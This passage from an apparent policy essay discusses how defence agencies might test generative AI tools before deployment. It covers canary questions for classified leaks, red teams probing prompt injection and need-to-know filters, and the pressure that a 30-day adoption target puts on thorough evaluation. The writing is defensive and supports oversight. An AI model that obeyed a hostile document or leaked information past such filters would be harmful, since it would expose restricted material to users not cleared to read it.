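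Public information about these programmes suggests that they mostly measure what a model could help someone do. An executive order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). In October, the company Scale published a benchmark of the risks models pose in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from Scale's partnership with CAISSI, which is apparently CAISI's new name.

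Such results are useful evidence about a supplier's model, but they can't replace a canary test. Developers often supply models to CAISI with safeguards reduced or removed, which helps evaluators find out what the models can do. But an authorising official needs to know how the finished tool behaves with its safeguards, document store and users in place.

Britain has a similar gap. In 2025 its government said the UK AI Security Institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm. The institute's work with CAISI on prompt injection shows it has relevant skills, but it doesn't appear to have published an assessment of a deployed defence tool.

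Outside experts can bring ideas that officials and suppliers lack. The technology nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the Pentagon's medical exercise, which covered summaries of clinical notes and an advisory chatbot, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). In Britain, specialist firms, larger diversified companies and AI developers sell assurance services, Imperial College London reports. A buyer should check whether a firm that offers to assess a model also sells AI models.

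Some of the available tools are still at an early stage. Galois' *Testing GAI* describes a mathematical framework the company is developing for defence, including protocols to prevent "classified spillage", but gives no test results.

It is probably best to divide the work. The supplier provides evidence and makes repairs, the operator writes the canaries and lists the unacceptable outcomes, and an independent government team carries out the attacks. A few outside experts with clearances can join that team, and experts without clearances can attack the invented documents. The supplier should not see the canaries before the test. The testers should report directly to the authorising official, because a project office that controls their budget could end a test when it starts to find problems.

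### Is there time for all this?

The Department of War memo calls for the latest models to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists authorisations to operate (ATOs) and testing among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It says the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute.

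Security is part of the case for evaluating quickly. A newer model can be harder to attack, as Astra was in Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, so a headquarters that spent months evaluating Astra would have kept using a more vulnerable model in the meantime. Staff who wait too long may also start using unapproved chatbots. And if a full evaluation takes six weeks while suppliers release models every month, each model will be out of date by the time the official approves it.

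The 30-day target is ambitious given the department's record. Vincent reports that ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil almost nine months after officials promised them. This delay doesn't prove that the target is impossible for updates, because adding a supplier for the first time takes longer than updating an existing supplier's model.

Much of a re-test can be quick. If each of the 6,000 canary questions takes ten seconds, a script can ask them all in about 17 hours one at a time, or in less than two hours ten at a time. Software can check the model's input for planted text and mark most of the answers. The red team and the exercise with analysts take weeks, but they can focus on what has changed.

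The Army already automates another part of the process. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a service, opened in October, that lets companies test their code against Army standards in an isolated environment. They get results almost immediately, while manual authorisation often takes months. Gabe Chiulli, who wrote the critical memo about NGC2 and is now the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to get "the green check mark" within minutes. David Wright, the chief architect at the Army's software centre, said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements". The Army also plans to use frontier AI models to strengthen its security tools and help decide which faults to fix first.

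Gatekeeper, as Mitchell describes it, checks code. A green check mark wouldn't show that a search enforces need-to-know or that a model resists a hostile document. But the Army could add a test store, eight accounts and a set of canary questions to Gatekeeper, and require each new version of a tool to pass tests that use them.

Automated tests mostly repeat known attacks, so a new model still needs a red team. Giving users access in stages can limit the harm while that team works. In the example, the headquarters could run the automated tests on the first two days and then give the new model to the 12 analysts with full access. The red team would have until day 30 to attack it before anyone else could use it. This would meet the 30-day target for some users, while those from whom the model must withhold the most information would wait until the red team had tested it.

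A staged rollout works only if the headquarters chooses the first group by what its members are allowed to read. Even in a pilot with only 12 volunteers, a failed filter could show each of them information they aren't allowed to read if they come from different compartments.

Narrower permissions also save time, because a red team has much less to test in a model that can only search and draft than in one that can also send email. If the headquarters later lets its tool send messages, it could keep the old, tested model for that job until the new one has passed. It could also skip some monthly releases, perhaps installing only every third version unless one in between fixes a serious flaw.

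These measures deal with most of the objection, but they don't remove the pressure to lower the pass mark. The memo requires measurements of deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but its unclassified text doesn't require any measurement of leaks. A project leader who has to report speed every month has a strong reason to treat a three-week red-team exercise as an obstacle. The memo doesn't say whether the Barrier Removal Board may waive such an exercise. If the board waives one, the authorising official should record which exposure route remains untested and keep the tool away from information that could leak through it.
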